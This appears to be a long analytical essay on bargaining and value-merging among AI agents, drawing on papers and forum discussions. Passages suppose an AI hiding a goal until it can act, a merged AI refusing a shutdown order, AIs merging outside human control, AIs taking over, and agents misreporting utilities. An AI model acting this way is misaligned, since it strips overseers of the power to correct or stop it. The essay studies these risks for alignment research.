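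*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the forum user Diffractor, discusses how the CoCo value, a bargaining rule for parties who can pay each other, encourages threats. If you gain an option that you don't care about but the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid, the rule lets you demand $500 for not using it. Everyone therefore has a reason to invent worse ways to hurt the others, purely to improve their own bargaining position.

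Agreeing to ignore extortion and respond only to legitimate bargaining would help the parties, but the two are hard to tell apart. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, compare someone who demands at least $80 of a shared $100, someone who demands at least $50, and a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95. Only the first seems close to blackmail, but all three refuse deals that would leave them better off than no deal.

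Diffractor suggests counting a party's fallback only if it is sincere, meaning that it is the party's best response to what the other would do once talks have failed. Ruining the thumbtack AI's winnings makes no paperclips, so the device wouldn't count, and the fallback would return to 0.56 and 0.24. Diffractor admits that a game can have many sincere fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose among them, and that with more than two parties it is unclear what each coalition could expect from the parties outside it.

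One commenter on the post argued that an agent able to choose its whole policy in advance might well commit to carrying out a threat, so the threat would not be merely hypothetical. The commenter also observed that a rule based on sincere fallbacks gives agents a reason to change their preferences beforehand so that a harmful fallback becomes sincere. The fallback could instead be whatever actually happens when talks break down, but nobody can observe that if the parties always reach a deal.

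### What the ROSE value tries to fix

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, limits what a party can gain from a threat. In the version for two parties who can pay each other, chance decides who has the initiative. That party chooses an action on the assumption that the other will do what is best for itself, then offers the other just enough money to cooperate and claims the rest of the surplus. The other party can reply by proposing the plan that is best for both together, guaranteeing the first party the amount it could have extracted and keeping whatever remains. Each party's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two orders.

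Suppose Alice has the initiative, Bob could make $41 by doing what is best for himself, and together they could make $60. Alice pays Bob so that he ends up with just over $41, and she keeps almost $19. Now suppose she has a button that destroys $30 of Bob's money whatever he does. If she presses it, he could make only $11 alone, but their joint total also falls to $30, so she can still keep only almost $19 and gains nothing from the button.

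In the server negotiation, suppose the resource agent can spread lies if the talks fail, which would lower the honesty agent's utility for no sale from 0 to −1. Under Nash's solution, the chance of the omission then rises from 75% to 100%, and the honesty agent's utility falls from 1.25 to 1. The ROSE solution remains an even chance of the omission and full disclosure. It depends on the best outcome each party could demand without making the other prefer no sale, and the honesty agent would accept the resource agent's favourite deal even without the threat.

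But the ROSE value doesn't protect the thumbtack AI from the device. Before the device exists, the paperclip AI can demand at most 0.76, because the thumbtack AI would rather fight than accept less than 0.24. The device removes that limit, and the ROSE division becomes 0.78 to 0.22, the same as Nash's. A threat that takes effect only if the victim refuses to give in can still benefit the party making it, unlike a button that does the same damage in every case. Diffractor acknowledges this weakness and points out that the benefit depends on what that party could gain from the threatened action, rather than on how much the victim would suffer. If the action would earn one party $10 and cost the other $100, the victim pays about $10 to prevent it.

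Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions, so the parties would have to bargain again over which to use. Resistance to threats can also hurt ordinary sellers. A baker with a loaf he would otherwise throw away gets only a cent for it, however much the customer wants it, because refusing to hand it over gives him no bargaining power. To cover his costs, he has to agree on a price before he bakes.

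### Changing one's own utility function

An AI may also be able to improve its position by changing what it wants. Miller and colleagues argue that this will often be worthwhile when the AI expects the change to serve its current utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. If nobody could see the change, the AI could get the same benefits by behaving differently and keeping its goals.

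In the simplest example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them would suffer enormously from getting less than $80, the other will probably offer $80. Adopting this utility function works only against an opponent who hasn't adopted it too, because two agents who each insist on $80 can't agree and both get nothing.

Rescaling an agent's utility function doesn't affect Nash's solution, but an agent can still gain an advantage by changing the function's curvature. Suppose one agent values money linearly, the other values it by the square root of the amount, and no deal is worth zero to both. Under Nash's solution, the linear agent gets two-thirds of the money and the other gets one-third. If the second agent visibly changes itself to value money linearly too, it gets half. That is better by its old utility function as well, since √½ is larger than √⅓.

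An AI could also give itself a strong aversion to breaking promises, which would make its promises and threats credible. It could make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers would leave it alone. In a stranger case, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. It changes itself to suffer terribly whenever anyone makes a green paperclip. Its enemies then make green paperclips, which serves its original goal. Miller and colleagues say we should be very uncertain about which changes an AI would choose, because nobody knows what negotiations it will expect to face.

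It is dangerous for several AIs to make themselves inflexible at once. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that early AGIs might bargain badly even if they are highly capable in other ways. They might then make incompatible demands in high-stakes negotiations, with consequences as serious as war between great powers.

An agent that willingly merges its values with others' can end up working against its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and rewrite themselves to weight both goals equally. They then meet a more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. The allies calculate that the extra thumbtacks would outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip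 maximiser now works to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change looked like an improvement by the values it held at the time.

It could have protected itself by also committing, at the first merger, to refuse any later change that its original utility function would reject. That safeguard might make the thumbtack maximiser trust it less. The thumbtack maximiser wants assurance that its partner will keep valuing thumbtacks, and this partner would still consult its old goal whenever it considered changing again.

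## What changes when the parties hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem yields fixed weights only if the parties agree on how likely each outcome is. When they disagree, each expects to win a bet against the other. An agent with fixed weights can't always make that bet for them, so both parties may prefer a different kind of merger.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the color. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Tossing a fair coin for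 the cake would give each an expected utility of only 15, so the gain comes entirely from their disagreement.

Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that no fixed weights produce this bet. The robot decides after seeing the color, and by then the color doesn't affect how much anyone values a slice. If Alice's share of the total weight is below one-third, Bob gets the whole cake. If it is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot halves the cake, and if it is above two-thirds, Alice gets everything. At exactly one-third, halving the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, so the robot could let the color decide between those two options, but Alice would still never get more than half.

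### Weights that follow the predictions

Critch worked out what the merged agent has to do instead. Suppose it makes a series of observations and acts after each one. Its policy is Pareto-optimal, by the parties' own estimates at the start, if and only if there are starting weights for which it always chooses the action α that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁) · E₁[U₁ | hᵢ, α] + w₂ · P₂(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁) · E₂[U₂ | hᵢ, α].

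- w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, which are not negative and add up to 1.
- o₁…oᵢ are the observations up to step i, a₁…aᵢ₋₁ are the agent's earlier actions, and hᵢ is the history containing both.
- Pⱼ is the probability that party j's original beliefs gave to those observations, given those actions.
- Uⱼ is party j's utility function.
- Eⱼ is the utility that party j's own beliefs, updated on the history, predict if the agent does α now and follows its policy afterwards.

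The action α can also be a lottery over actions. The formula is recursive because the value of acting now depends on what the policy will do later, so we solve it backwards from the last step.

The geometric argument for fixed weights still applies, so every policy on the frontier maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] at the outset, where each expectation now uses that party's own beliefs. An agent would maximise the same sum if it believed that with probability w₁ the world is as party 1 describes it and it should pursue U₁, and with probability w₂ the world is as party 2 describes it and it should pursue U₂. As this agent observes the world, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each by the probability that party assigned to the observations and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The updated probabilities are the new weights.

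With equal starting weights, a robot that sees a red cake changes its weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

The weights can change quickly. Suppose the resource agent and the honesty agent merge with equal weights before approaching several suppliers. The resource agent thinks each supplier will accept an opening offer with probability 0.9, independently of the others, while the honesty agent thinks the probability is 0.3. Each acceptance triples the ratio of the resource agent's weight to the honesty agent's, and each refusal divides it by seven.

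| Observed so far | Resource agent | Honesty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One acceptance | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Two acceptances | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Three acceptances | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Three acceptances, then a refusal | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Both agents like these terms beforehand because each expects, by its own beliefs, to hold about 0.69 of the weight after the first supplier replies. But the reply also affects decisions unrelated to opening offers. With the utilities from the earlier server negotiation, equal weights lead the merged agent to leave out the awkward fact. If the first supplier refuses, the honesty agent's weight becomes seven times the resource agent's, and the merged agent discloses everything in later deals.

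### A test in a grid world

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, which Critch and Russell wrote with Nishant Desai, puts such an agent on a simulated frozen lake. One party wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that it has a 20% chance of slipping in an unintended direction on each move.

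In a world where every move succeeds, the agent first heads for goal 2. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of the first party by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so eight in a row multiply them by about six. At the ninth frame, the agent turns towards goal 1. In a slippery world, the agent's first move fails. The first party had given that failure a probability of zero, so its weight falls to zero and stays there.

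The researchers also simulated the losing party's expectations at each point. In the first run, the second party thought it had a good chance of success until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. In the slippery world, the first party's expectations collapsed at once. The experiment confirms that the algorithm behaves as the theorem requires. It doesn't test the paper's concern that real parties might be tempted to leave the deal, because the simulated parties are only sets of beliefs and rewards and can't try to leave.

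### Losing influence by predicting badly

Caring intensely about the outcome does little to protect a party's influence. If the honesty agent's utilities were 1,000 times larger and the deal left its starting weight unchanged, seven more acceptances would outweigh the difference, because 3⁷ is 2,187. If people shared control of a system with an AI that forecast better than they did, these terms would steadily reduce their weight, however good their values were.

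Economists have found a similar effect in markets. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, which consumers survive in the long run depends only on their beliefs and how heavily they discount the future, not on what they want to consume.

A party loses less weight if it is willing to learn. Suppose the honesty agent had started with even odds that the acceptance rate was 0.9 or 0.3. It would then have given any series of replies at least half the probability that the resource agent gave it, so its weight could never have fallen below one-third. In the original example, its weight falls towards zero because it is certain of the wrong rate.

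The merged agent no longer has one fixed utility function in Harsanyi's sense. Its policy is fixed from the start, but the sum it maximises depends on what it has seen, so two copies that met different suppliers would develop different priorities. We can restore a single utility function by adding the imaginary coin to the description of the world. The agent then treats whose values are right as a question of fact and learns the answer from evidence. Critch calls the coin a fiction, but suggests that people who implicitly compromise between several outlooks in this way might feel they were discovering moral truths.

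The recursion leaves the starting weights open, so the parties still have to bargain over those.

### Who would go on disagreeing?

The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs but don't change their own in response. A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann suggests that this should be rare. If two rational agents start from the same prior and their current estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2020), Critch called Aumann's assumptions "robustly wrong as a descriptor of the real world", though a useful starting point. AIs trained by different developers on different data might well start from different priors, though two copies of one model with different goals probably wouldn't.

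Some disagreements come only from private information, and betting on those would be a mistake. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, his confidence should change her mind. Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in return for his information, but his recursion doesn't cover such trades.

Parts of one model usually share the same beliefs about the world. If the purchasing model's honesty and its interest in resources both rely on one estimate of how often suppliers discover a bluff, they assign the same probability to every observation, and their weights never change. Small shards seem likely to share estimates in this way because they make no forecasts of their own. Ngo's subagents, which are as large as whole worldviews, could differ more. A worldview built around honesty might include the belief that suppliers usually discover bluffs, while one built around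 resources might include the opposite belief.

Even these parts would see the same evidence. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about two observers of the same endless stream of data. If neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, their forecasts eventually converge. The weights then stop moving, but they don't return to their starting values, so an early run of good predictions could permanently raise a part's weight.

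The theorem describes terms that parties would accept in advance, but a trained model's parts never agreed to any terms, so the shift in influence may not happen inside a model. Influence would move towards the better forecaster only if training happened to produce that effect or a designer built a mechanism for it, such as a prediction market among subagents.

### Should a merger honor the bet?

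Critch's agent judges each party's utility by that party's beliefs, so it never forms a single set of beliefs about the world. Economists have mostly asked for an agent with one set of beliefs and one utility function. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, recounts earlier proofs that if such an agent respects every unanimous preference, and the parties' beliefs differ, one party dictates its choices.

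The problem remains when the parties' beliefs are vaguer. Nakamura lets each party consider many probability distributions, some more plausible than others, and lets the merged agent leave options unranked. Any distribution the merged agent finds most plausible must also be among the most plausible for every party with a positive weight. If no distribution is among the most plausible for all the parties, at least one of them must have zero weight. For example, two parties whose single most plausible estimates of a probability are 0.90 and 0.89 can't both have positive weight. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds Kurata and Nakamura's principle that the merged agent must not make a comparison that no party would make. All the parties can then have positive weight only if they share one exact probability distribution.

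The usual solution is to respect fewer unanimous preferences. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from fighting, so both prefer the duel, but only because at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances. Mongin (2017) calls such cases "spurious unanimity" and argues that society has no duty to respect them.

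Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the merged agent to follow the parties' shared preferences only when the parties agree on the probabilities involved. They prove that its utility function must then be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, and its beliefs a weighted sum of their beliefs. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) object that parties can agree on a probability by accident. In their example, the parties see different evidence and all assign an event a probability of three-quarters, but any two of them could pool their evidence and prove that the event won't happen.

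Pivato and Tchouante use events to which people with very different beliefs assign almost the same probability. Two AIs may disagree about where between 0 and 1 a measurement will fall, but if their beliefs are reasonably smooth, both will think there is about a one-in-ten chance that its hundredth decimal digit is 7, and they will agree even more closely about later digits. Pivato and Tchouante require only that when all the parties prefer one series of bets on ever-finer events like these to another, the merged agent does not end up with the opposite preference. Under some technical assumptions, this holds exactly when the merged agent's utility function is a sum of the parties' utilities with fixed, non-negative weights. The condition places no limits on the merged agent's beliefs, which Pivato and Tchouante treat as a separate problem. New evidence doesn't change the parties' preferences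 over these bets, so it gives no reason to change the weights.

The two approaches recommend different things. With equal weights, an agent following Critch's recursion approves the duel because it counts a gain of 0.10 for each man. A Pivato and Tchouante agent that gives each man a weight of 1 scores the duel at −4, whoever it expects to win, and rejects it. That seems right for a planner who cares about both men, but the same agent would halve the cake, giving Alice and Bob 20 each when both could have expected 27. AIs that are free to refuse a merger would judge the terms by their own beliefs, as Alice and Bob do, so they have reason to insist on the bet. Fixed weights suit a designer who chooses on the parties' behalf and doesn't want any of them to lose influence because of a mistaken forecast.

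## Which values a merger erases

A party whose weight never changes can still end up with nothing. Ngo illustrates this with two agents whose utilities are linear in cake, so each slice is worth as much to them as the first. An agent maximising a weighted sum of their utilities gives the whole cake to whichever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all divisions, so no weights make it prefer an even split.

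Indifference would probably also leave one agent with everything, because one agent's cakes will usually be slightly easier to make. A commenter in another discussion of AI mergers similarly worried that the merged agent would completely ignore whichever utility function was harder to optimise, and that random events might determine which one that was.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ngo that truly linear agents would accept these terms as a gamble with a higher expected return. Suppose a bakery can make ten cakes a day of an easier kind or six of a harder kind, and each agent thinks the kind it wants is equally likely to be either. If they split the bakery's time equally, each gets five cakes or three, so each expects four. A merged agent that weights them equally makes only the easier kind, so each has an even chance of ten cakes or none and expects five, and an agent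 that still prefers the split because it is safer doesn't value cakes linearly.

Greenblatt's reply works for the agents Ngo described, as long as they merge before they learn whose cakes are easier to make. An agent that already knows it will lose would refuse to merge. But a value inside a single model may be unable to refuse, so it could lose everything without ever having had a chance to win.

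### How the minority's share depends on the utilities

Most people value a tenth cake less than a first, and parties like that do better. Suppose a merged agent divides one resource between a majority with a weight of 0.9 and a minority with a weight of 0.1. It moves resources to the minority for as long as a little more adds more to the weighted sum there than it would with the majority. If both parties end up with something, their weighted gains from a little more must be equal:

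0.9 × u′(1 − x) = 0.1 × u′(x),

where x is the minority's share and u′ is the rate at which utility rises as a share grows. For square roots, this gives x/(1 − x) = (0.1/0.9)² = 1/81, so the minority gets 1/82 of the resource.

| Both parties' utility from a share x | Rate of gain, u′(x) | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0% |
| √x | 1/(2√x) | 1.2% |
| ln x | 1/x | 10% |
| −1/x | 1/x² | 25% |

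The minority's share equals its weight only in the logarithmic case. With linear utilities, in the first row, the rate of gain stays at 1, and a minority gets nothing even if its weight is just under one-half. In every other row, the rate of gain grows without limit as a share shrinks towards zero, so a minority with any positive weight gets something.

A small share of the resource may also give the minority a disproportionate amount of utility. With square-root utilities, 1.2% of the resource gives the minority 11% of the utility it would get from the whole resource. If the majority's utility is linear and only the minority's is a square root, the minority's share of the resource falls to about 0.3%.

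### Values that are cheap to satisfy

A minority does best if it doesn't need much. Suppose the majority's utility is linear in the resource, while the minority's rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 1% and then stays flat. Over that first 1%, the minority's utility rises 100 times as fast as the majority's. With weights of 0.1 for the minority and 0.9 for the majority, the minority's weighted gain is 0.1 × 100 = 10 per unit, against 0.9 for the majority, so the merged agent satisfies the minority completely and gives the majority the other 99%. Any minority weight above about 1% is enough, provided that both utilities run from 0 for nothing to 1 for the party's best outcome.

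If we swap the weights, the division stays the same. A majority that needs only 1% of the resources gets it, and the linear minority gets the other 99% even though its weight is 0.1. Someone who judged the merged agent by how it used most of its resources would think the merger had favored the linear value, although the majority got everything it wanted.

This complicates a proposal that AI developers should satisfy an AI's unintended preferences, such as a wish for high scores from a grader, whenever doing so takes few resources. The proposal compares such preferences to hunger, which makes people dangerous mainly when they have no honest way to eat. But it warns about an AI whose motives are 90% preferences of this kind and 10% ambitious ones. Once developers satisfy the first kind, the AI acts almost entirely on the ambitious ones, although it also has more to lose if someone catches it.

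Some values can't be satisfied with a small share of resources. A wish that nobody anywhere ever lies applies to everything the merged agent does, so setting aside 1% of the universe for honest conversation would not be enough.

Even a minority goal with linear utility can survive the merger if it is compatible with the majority's goal. Suppose the majority, with a weight of 0.9, wants as many servers as possible, and the minority, with a weight of 0.1, wants as many solar-powered servers as possible. Using only solar power would reduce the number of servers by 5%. The merged agent scores 0.9 without solar power and 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955 with it, so it uses solar power for every server. If solar power reduced the number of servers by more than about 11%, the merged agent wouldn't use it at all.

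### Values deleted for simplicity

Keeping track of a value takes computing power, even if the value never changes a decision. In the discussion of *Value systematization*, the commenter who modelled moral rules as a sum of utilities suggested that agents would delete such values. The example is a psychopath who loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. He would lose far more money and power than the thrill is worth, so he never acts on the urge, and he conditions himself to remove it. If the urge were sometimes strong enough to act on, he could replace it with one that arises only in those cases. Either way, he makes the same choices with less calculation.

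Deleting a value from a merged agent's utility function is harmless only if that value would never have affected the agent's choices. Suppose a merged agent gives paperclips a weight of 0.9 and thumbtacks a weight of 0.1, both linear, and one piece of metal makes one of either. The agent makes only paperclips, so it can drop thumbtacks from its utility function without changing what it does. If someone then invents a process that makes ten thumbtacks from the same piece of metal, an agent with the original function would switch entirely to thumbtacks, because ten thumbtacks score 1.0 and one paperclip scores 0.9. The simplified agent would keep making paperclips. A thumbtack AI that accepted a low weight because it hoped for such an invention should therefore insist that the merged agent never simplify its function.

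A trained model might lose a value in the same way. If honesty never affected which answers earned reward, the model could lose it before encountering a situation where honesty would have made a difference.

A value can also disappear because it is the only one left out of a merger. Ngo imagines an AI that replaces all but one of its values with a single broad one. The remaining value is now disproportionately complex, so the AI can make its values much simpler by discarding it. Suppose ten values are equally complex. Dropping one reduces their total complexity by a tenth. But if a single value of the same complexity first replaces the other nine, dropping the tenth reduces the total by half, so the pressure to drop it grows even though the value is no weaker.

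This pressure could also remove bad values. Suppose an AI behaves well only because it is waiting for a chance to pursue a hidden goal. If that goal rarely affects its actions directly, caring about human values for their own sake may be simpler, and Ngo suggests that training might push the AI that way.

He also warns against assuming that AIs will unify their values as eagerly as moral philosophers do. People seldom feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, and that urge may be strongest in morality. An AI with a weak drive for simplicity could keep many odd values indefinitely.

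### Rules that survive only as means

A value can seem to survive a merger when it has become only a means to another value. Ngo's example comes from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that identifies five foundations of morality. He observes that many Westerners prioritize preventing harm and treat the other four foundations as means to it. They are much less likely than other people to condemn acts that violate those four but hurt nobody, such as eating a dead person who had consented to being eaten.

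Ngo suggests that an AI's internal representations of good behavior might stay much the same even if the AI came to value that behavior as a means rather than an end. If so, researchers who found a representation of honesty in the network would not know whether the AI still valued honesty for its own sake.

Ngo describes the same danger in terms of shards, whose negotiations might produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power. He is therefore sceptical when people cite shards as a reason to think AI risk is very unlikely. A forum commenter similarly argued that a mix of shards needn't produce mixed behavior, because a closely correlated group can take control. Suppose one value has a weight of 0.3 and seven others have 0.1 each. The largest outweighs any one of the others, but four small ones that favor the same plan outweigh it with a combined 0.4.

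A rule also changes when it becomes a term in a weighted sum. Someone who follows the rule "don't lie" won't tell one lie to stop other people from telling five, but an agent that merely counts lies as bad would, because five lies are worse than one. The parties could have the merged agent count only its own lies, but it would then lie today to avoid having to lie twice next year.

If honesty has any finite weight, a large enough gain in other values will outweigh a lie, however the agent counts lies. An infinite weight would prevent this, but then the smallest change in the chance of a lie would override every other consideration, and honesty would in effect erase the other values. An infinite weight would also violate the continuity axiom that Harsanyi's theorem requires.

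Others discussing Ngo's post doubted that people lose the values they claim to have replaced. One thought that in many self-described hardcore utilitarians, a somewhat confused verbal part fights with the other parts and sometimes suppresses them. Another argued that a person's simplified rules are only a description of their values, and that someone who follows the rules where the description is wrong will probably feel bad, because the original values are still there. If the same is true of AIs, a model that adopted a merged utility function might still act on values that the function left out.

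### Values that don't fit one ranking

Some values conflict so badly that no utility function can respect all of them. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about how to compare populations. One of these results starts from four principles that many people find plausible:

- There is some population, with everyone equally and extremely well off, that is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.
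- Making everyone better off, and also adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make a population worse.
- If we add enough badly off people to a well-off group, the result is no better than a population of the same size in which everyone is equal and only slightly better off than the people we added.
- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

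Suppose everyone in the first principle's ideal population has a welfare of 100. The second principle implies that this population is no better than one where those people have 101 and a huge number of others have 1. The third implies that this second population is no better than an equally large one where everyone has 2. The fourth implies that a population where everyone has 3 is better than that one. But if a life with a welfare of 3 is barely worth living, the first principle makes the original population at least as good as this last one, so the original population would have to be better than itself.

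A utility function ranks every pair of populations, so it must violate at least one of these principles, whatever weights the parties choose. An agent that leaves some pairs unranked can avoid outright violations, but Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two comparisons in the circle unranked. If only one were unranked, the others would together imply its ranking.

Such an agent must still decide what to do when it can't rank its options. Eckersley suggests that it might do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, but concedes that none of these is ideal.

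A fixed weight can also stop protecting a value when circumstances change. Eckersley's example is a planner who maximizes a weighted sum of total and average welfare. Suppose that, in a world of 8 billion people, the planner sets the weights so that raising everyone's welfare by one point counts equally in both terms. If the population grows to 8 trillion, the same improvement counts 1,000 times as much in the total as in the average. Average welfare then has almost no effect on the planner's choices, although its weight hasn't changed.

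Eckersley expects similar conflicts between almost any competing goals, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. The proofs about populations don't establish that. A model's goals of being honest and acquiring resources, for example, might fit easily into one ranking.

A merger can also erase values that depend on context. Ngo argued that rewriting context-dependent rules as utility functions only moves the problem of resolving clashes between them to the choice of functions. Clashes make up only a small part of the situations the rules cover, so their resolution depends on fine details of the functions we choose. For example, many utility functions could match the purchasing model's habit of answering direct questions accurately. Some would give honesty a large weight when the model fills in an order form that asks no questions, and others would give it none. The model's past behavior doesn't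 show which function is right, so an arbitrary choice could remove honesty from how the model fills in the form.

### Absent parties and AIs that people can shut down

A value that nobody represents when the parties set the weights gets a weight of zero. Inside a model, this could happen to a shard that isn't active at the time. When separate AIs merge, it could happen to human values if nobody represents humanity.

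One commenter compared coordination between AIs to European colonialism. The European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully. A Native American who expected to benefit from the laws the Europeans used among themselves would have been disastrously wrong. The example shows that powers can cooperate with each other while excluding everyone else, though it doesn't show that AIs will do so.

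An absent party can still benefit if one of the negotiators cares about it. If an AI with half the total weight gives human welfare a tenth of the weight in its utility function, human welfare has a weight of 0.05 in the merged function. This may be enough if satisfying people takes only a small part of the resources, as it was for the minority that needed 1%. But if human welfare were linear in resources, it would get nothing when another linear value had a larger weight.

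A merger may also be incompatible with human control. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* observes that an AI that lets people shut down or change it and its successors seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't. Suppose a company can switch off its purchasing AI, and this AI merges with one that nobody can switch off. If the merged agent obeys the company's order to shut down, the second AI loses whatever it put into the merger. If the merged agent refuses, the purchasing AI has helped build a successor that people can't control. Either way, one of the two AIs has a reason to reject the deal. The post adds that the same problem arises if both AIs accept human control but in different ways, for example because two companies each expect to have the final say.

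Adding obedience to the weighted sum doesn't guarantee that the merged agent will obey. If continuing to operate is worth 0.6 and obeying a shutdown order is worth 0.1, the agent will continue. The parties could instead give the company a right to stop the merged agent regardless of the sum. The second AI might agree if it thought a shutdown was unlikely, or if it received something in return. The AIs could also trade without merging, so that the company kept control of its own AI.

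AIs under human control would still be at a disadvantage if a full merger is more efficient than these alternatives. The post doesn't estimate how large the disadvantage would be. If it is small, developers could keep their AIs under control without falling far behind, but a large disadvantage will put them under pressure to give up control to keep pace.

### Can threatened values protect themselves?

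Shards have some protection if, as Turner expects, they judge a utility function before adopting it. In his example of a mind that values dogs and diamonds, the dog shard could foresee that a linear sum would turn everything into diamonds. It might then insist on a function in which each of the first few dogs counts far more than the millionth. Under the square-root function from the table, for example, some resources would always go to dogs.

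A shard needs influence over the mind's reflection to do this, and its everyday strength is a poor guide to how much influence it will have. One critic imagines someone who loudly enjoys mocking an opposing group but feels a quiet unease about it. The unease may win once the person thinks it over. Small values may therefore survive more often than their current strength suggests, and large ones less often.

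In his reply to *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Turner agreed that it may be hard to get the diamond shard to form properly in the first place, before any bargaining between shards. He called this one of the main ways he expects his plan to go wrong, though he thinks fairly simple interventions would plausibly fix it. If they don't, no later bargain can give diamonds the right weight, because the shard will represent a different value.

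### What a small difference in values costs

Some writers believe that losing even a minor value can be disastrous. Value fragility is the claim that when two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimises intensely will tend to be worth very little to the other. An interview on AXRP mentions an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which an AI learns human values except boredom. Such an AI might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

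For example, suppose an AI plans 1,000 days for someone and can choose from 1,000 experiences, whose quality ranges evenly from 0.9 to 1. The average quality is 0.95 if the person has each experience once, and 1 if they repeat the best one every day. An AI that doesn't value variety will choose repetition, giving up all the variety to raise quality by about 5%.

Variety could instead get a weight of 0.1 and quality a weight of 0.9, with variety measured as the fraction of the 1,000 experiences that the person has. Replacing a repeated day with a new experience then adds 0.1/1,000 to the total score for variety and subtracts at most 0.09/1,000 for lower quality, so the AI includes every experience once. A modest weight on variety preserves all the variety that a weight of zero would lose, so it matters if a merged agent deletes a value that seems unimportant.

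A forum essay on value fragility argues that discussions often exaggerate the danger by imagining AIs that want paperclips, a goal very different from human values. A better example of a small difference in values would be an AI with slightly odd ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. In ordinary situations, it would mostly act like an AI with the intended ideas. The difference might become large only if it searched through extreme options.

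Total and average utilitarianism, for example, rank every option the same way if the number of people is fixed, because the total is the average multiplied by the number of people. They diverge when an agent can create new people. A total utilitarian might then prefer an enormous population with low welfare, and an average utilitarian a small one with high welfare. The loss from a small difference in values therefore depends on what the merged agent has the power to change, and pooling its members' resources may give it more power.

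The essay finds no strong argument that a world with several powerful AIs would be less fragile than a world with one, though many people expect it to be. If one AI wants paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, a merger between them may produce a universe full of office supplies. Someone who doesn't value office supplies gains nothing from the mixture. Even if the AIs have many complicated values, those might not include the ones that person cares about. According to the essay, interactions between AIs might restrain them or produce something better, but nobody has explained how.

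Fragility could also make AIs less willing to cooperate with people. An AI whose values differ slightly from ours might expect a future under human control to be nearly worthless to it, and we might expect the same of a future under its control. Each side would then have much to gain by taking over.

The essay suggests that people could reduce this conflict by making credible commitments to share power and to take AIs' preferences into account. People would have to give up the least to an AI that could get 99% of its possible utility from a small amount of resources. That AI would have little to gain from seizing the rest, as long as it trusted people to keep their commitments.

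## Honesty, enforcement and alternatives to a weighted sum

A merger that would benefit every party can still fail. Its terms depend on what the parties say they want, so each may gain by lying. A party that later learns the merged agent will do nothing for it also has a reason to break the deal. These problems also help explain why rational states sometimes fight wars that a bargain could have avoided. States misrepresent their strength and resolve, and they can't always commit to keeping an agreement.

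### A small lie

In the server negotiation, the resource agent assigns a utility of 0 to no sale, 1 to full disclosure and 3 to omitting one fact, while the honesty agent assigns them 0, 2 and 1. If the agents rescale their utilities to run from 0 to 1 and add them with equal weights, neither can gain by multiplying all its reported utilities by 1,000, but an agent can still gain by telling a smaller lie about them.

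| Reports | Full disclosure | Omitted fact | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1.33 | 1.50 | Omission |
| Honesty agent reports the omission as 0.6 instead of 1 | 1.33 | 1.30 | Disclosure |
| Resource agent also reports disclosure as 0 instead of 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 | Omission |
| Honesty agent then reports the omission as 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |

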